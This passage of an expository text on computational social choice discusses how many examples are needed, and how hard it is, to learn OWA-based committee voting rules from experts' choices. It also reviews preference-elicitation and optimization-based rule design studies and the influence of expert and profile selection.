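The table and the appendix also give different lower bounds, k − 2 in one and k − 1 in the other. The appendix's proof mistakenly gives a candidate the weight for his place in the whole ranking instead of his place among the committee's members. The two elections above avoid this problem, so k − 1 is the exact dimension for the Borda vector when there are more candidates than seats. It is also exact for the cardinal rule. Numerical ballots carry more information than rankings, but the weights are no harder to learn because there are still only k of them.

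A low dimension doesn't fully determine how many examples are enough. In the general theorem that Xia quotes, the lower bound on that number is proportional to the dimension divided by ε, but the upper bound also contains the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If an answer can be any set of tied committees, that logarithm is roughly as large as the number of committees, which is 17 trillion for 100 candidates and ten seats.

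Caragiannis and Fehrs avoided this problem for rules on approval ballots. The winners depend only on which committees score more than which others, and each difference in score is linear in the unknown numbers. A theorem by Warren and Alon limits how many patterns of positive, negative and zero differences can occur. Applying the same argument to the k weights of an OWA rule shows that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of examples needed grows no faster than $k^2\log m$.

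This dimension is very low compared with that of the class of all committee scoring rules, which can give a separate score to every set of k places in a ranking. Xia puts the dimension of that class between $\binom{m}{k}-2$ and $\binom{m}{k}-1$. For six candidates and three seats, that is 18 or 19, compared with 2 for OWA rules with the Borda vector. For 100 candidates and ten seats, it is about 17 trillion, compared with 9. A designer who assumes an OWA rule gives up nearly all of this flexibility but can learn the rule from a realistic number of examples.

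### When the vector is unknown too

Xia's bound for the ordinal rule assumes that the designer already knows the intrinsic utility vector. If not, let $N_{jr}(S)$ be the number of voters who rank their j-th favourite member of S in place r. Then

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{r=1}^{m}w_ju_r\,N_{jr}(S).$$

The score is linear in the km products $w_ju_r$, though not in the weights and the vector together, so Xia's theorem gives an upper bound of km on the Natarajan dimension. A voter's j-th favourite committee member can't rank higher than place j or lower than place m − k + j, so only k(m − k + 1) of the products ever occur. With 100 candidates and ten seats, this lowers the bound from 1,000 to 910.

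Treating every product as a separate unknown number gives the decomposable rules of Faliszewski and colleagues, which have a separate list of utilities for each position. An ordinal OWA rule has only k + m − 3 unknown numbers, or 107 in this example, once the first weight is fixed at 1 and the ends of the vector at 1 and 0. The theorem by Warren and Alon also covers products of two unknowns, and it shows that the number of examples needs to grow no faster than $k(k+m)\log m$. Treating the products as separate numbers would give a bound of $k^2m\log m$.

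Fitting the products separately is easier because it requires only linear inequalities, but the result may not be an OWA rule. The fitted numbers form a table with a row for each position, and they come from one list of weights and one vector only if the rows are proportional. A designer could instead alternate between fitting the weights with the vector fixed and fitting the vector with the weights fixed. Each step is then linear, but the process may stop at a pair that is not the best available.

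Even unlimited data may not determine the weights and the vector uniquely. For example, under the plurality vector, all weights after the first are irrelevant, so if the experts' choices always match SNTV, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) will fit any number of elections equally well. This is harmless if the designer keeps using the same rule. But if she treats the fitted weights as a description of how voters benefit from a committee and applies them to numerical ballots, the two lists of weights can produce different committees.

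The data can determine only the products $w_j(u_r-u_{r+1})$, up to a common factor. Two weights can therefore be compared only if the vector has a gap at a place that both of their positions can occupy. The k-approval vector has one gap, between places k and k + 1. If there are at least twice as many candidates as seats, then for every j, a voter's j-th favourite committee member can be on either side of this gap, so it is enough to identify all the weights.

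A small sample can also fail to distinguish different rules. In the six-voter election, {a1, a5, a6} wins under both SNTV and Chamberlin-Courant. The eight-voter election distinguishes them, because SNTV elects {a, b} and Chamberlin-Courant elects {c, d}. A designer who can choose which profiles to show the experts should therefore look for ones where the rules still under consideration disagree.

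### Finding weights that fit

Even with enough examples, finding the rule may take a long time. Caragiannis and Fehrs study rules for approval ballots in which a voter's score for a committee depends on how many candidates she approved and how many of them are on the committee. They prove that it is coW[1]-hard to decide whether any such rule, apart from the one that always declares a tie, makes a given committee win a single given election. An algorithm whose running time is f(k) times a polynomial is therefore very unlikely to exist.

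The proof turns a graph into an election. The given committee can win this election only under a rule that counts only ballots with exactly two approved candidates and applies first-only weights to them. Under that rule, the committee wins exactly when any k of the graph's vertices include two joined by an edge. One part of the election excludes rules that give points for ballots of any other length, which would exclude OWA rules too. Without that part, every ballot has two approved candidates, and the same argument covers cardinal OWA rules on approval ballots, as long as the first weight is positive.

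The difficulty comes from the number of rival committees, since each one adds an inequality. Greedy rules reduce this difficulty because they elect one member at a time. For a given order of election, the designer only has to compare each new member with the candidates still available, which takes at most km inequalities. Trying all k! orders is feasible for a small committee, but Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that the problem is NP-hard when k can be large.

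In practice, one can add the inequalities gradually. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) uses such a method to infer weights from past decisions. Applied to committees, it would find weights that satisfy a few inequalities, compute the winner under those weights, and add an inequality if the winner beats the expert's committee. In the six-voter election, starting with constant weights produces {a1, a2, a3}, and trying first-only weights next produces {a1, a5, a6}. Only these two rivals matter, so any non-increasing weights that pass both comparisons elect the expert's choice. Every round requires solving an election, which may be slow, but is fast for single-peaked rankings with non-increasing weights.

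Baak and colleagues developed their method for a person who chooses between options with uncertain costs. The operator sorts an option's costs across scenarios, so larger weights on the highest costs express caution. In their example, someone picks three of four items. The four possible selections have the sorted costs (21, 15, 14), (20, 16, 11), (19, 17, 13) and (18, 18, 13), and she picks the first. If her weights never increase and add up to 1, only (1/2, 1/2, 0) explains this choice. A single choice rarely narrows the weights this much, as the six-voter election shows.

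People are also inconsistent, so a single list of weights may not explain all their choices. For each choice, Baak and colleagues find the set of weight lists that explain it, then look for one list as close as possible to all these sets. An alternative is to look for the weights that would produce selections closest to the actual ones.

The method was tested on simulated decision makers with known weights, who usually chose 20 of 40 items with five costs each. Overall, observing one choice was about as informative as asking five questions of the form "do you prefer this selection or that one?", so 16 observed choices replace about 80 questions. On new problems with up to 60 items, the method wrongly predicted whether an item would be chosen for less than one item per problem on average. Any incorrect selection gets at least two items wrong, one included and one left out, so more than half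 of the predictions must have been exactly right.

The weights themselves were harder to recover. When the true weights were concentrated on the worst costs, about a fifth of randomly drawn lists of weights fit four observed choices perfectly. The method also tended to return (1, 0, ..., 0) whenever that list fit, because the software found it first. A designer should therefore report the range of weights that fit the data, particularly if she wants to interpret them. Baak and colleagues did not test real people, and they note that such a test would be difficult because nobody knows a person's true weights.

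### Searching for a rule that matches an ideal

A designer who can describe a good committee in general terms may not need experts to judge individual elections. In *Optimization-Based Voting Rule Design*, Faliszewski, Szufa and Talmon (2018) let the designer state where the winners should be on a line from 0 to 1, and then searched for a rule whose winners fall there. They simulated elections for ten seats, with 100 voters and 100 candidates spread uniformly over the line. They measured a committee's distance from the ideal with the same sand-pile method as the study of paths from k-Borda to Chamberlin-Courant.

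They searched two classes of rules, one with constant weights and any vector, the other with the Borda vector and any non-increasing weights. The search starts with random numbers, changes some of them slightly, and keeps the change if the average distance from the ideal falls. It took 3,000 steps for the vectors, but only 300 for the weights, because computing the winners is much slower. The results on new elections, where lower is better, include:

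| Ideal positions of the winners | Constant weights, best vector found | Borda vector, best weights found | Best familiar rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the centre | 0.041 | 0.049 | k-Borda, 0.049 |
| Evenly over the whole line | 0.104 | 0.042 | Chamberlin-Courant, 0.044 |
| Evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.042 | Harmonic Borda, 0.053 |
| Evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.073 | 0.044 | Harmonic Borda, 0.044 |
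| Half at 0.25, half at 0.75 | 0.185 | 0.060 | Harmonic Borda, 0.116 |

With the Borda vector, the search mostly rediscovered known families. It found constant weights for the centre, nearly first-only weights for the whole line, and best-t weights for two peaks. The weights for the range from 0.2 to 0.8 were roughly harmonic. For the range from 0.1 to 0.9 it found arithmetic weights, which earlier work on compromises between k-Borda and Chamberlin-Courant had not used. The search was simple and still arrived at these families, which is some evidence that researchers haven't overlooked a much better one, at least for elections like these.

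Constant weights did well only when the goal was to place all the winners at the centre. For an even spread over the whole line, the best vector found was close to plurality, and on new elections it did slightly worse than SNTV. Faliszewski and colleagues had hoped to find an easily computed rule that spreads winners widely, but they conclude that this class probably doesn't contain a really good one.

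The search missed a better rule in the class it covered, which their discussion doesn't mention. For the two peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, the best vector it found has a distance of 0.185, but SNTV, which belongs to that class, has a distance of 0.144. The search must have got stuck at a mediocre rule, so the poor results for constant weights are partly due to the search. The table shows the best results the search found, which may not be the best possible.

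When voters are spread uniformly, the ideal of an evenly spread committee is both diverse and proportional, so these tests can't show which of the two aims a rule serves. If most voters were near the centre, a proportional committee would have most of its members there, while a diverse one would still cover the whole line. A designer who cares about the difference has to include such elections in the search. The researchers also checked their rules with voters and candidates on a disc, where most of the rules behaved much as they had on the line.

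### The judgement behind the examples

The learning theorems assume that the correct answers come from a rule in the class, but experts may know things that are not on the ballots. If the theatre experts choose a small production because they have seen it and most visitors haven't, no rule based on visitors' votes can reliably reproduce that choice. The designer can still look for the OWA rule that disagrees with the experts least, and Xia notes that similar bounds apply, but more examples will not remove the remaining disagreement.

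A learned OWA rule can't favour a particular theatre, because it treats all candidates alike, but it can favour large groups over small ones. If the experts always fill the list with the most popular performances, constant weights will fit their choices, and visitors with unusual tastes may get nothing. If the experts try to include something for everyone, the same procedure will produce more concentrated weights. The choice of experts therefore strongly affects which rule is learned, and the site's visitors may reasonably want a say in who the experts are.

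The choice of profiles also matters, because the guarantees hold only for new profiles from the same distribution as the examples. If nearly all the visitors in the first ten weeks like the same plays, many different weights will reproduce the experts' lists. Those weights may produce very different lists once the site attracts a second audience with different tastes, and the site would then need its experts again.
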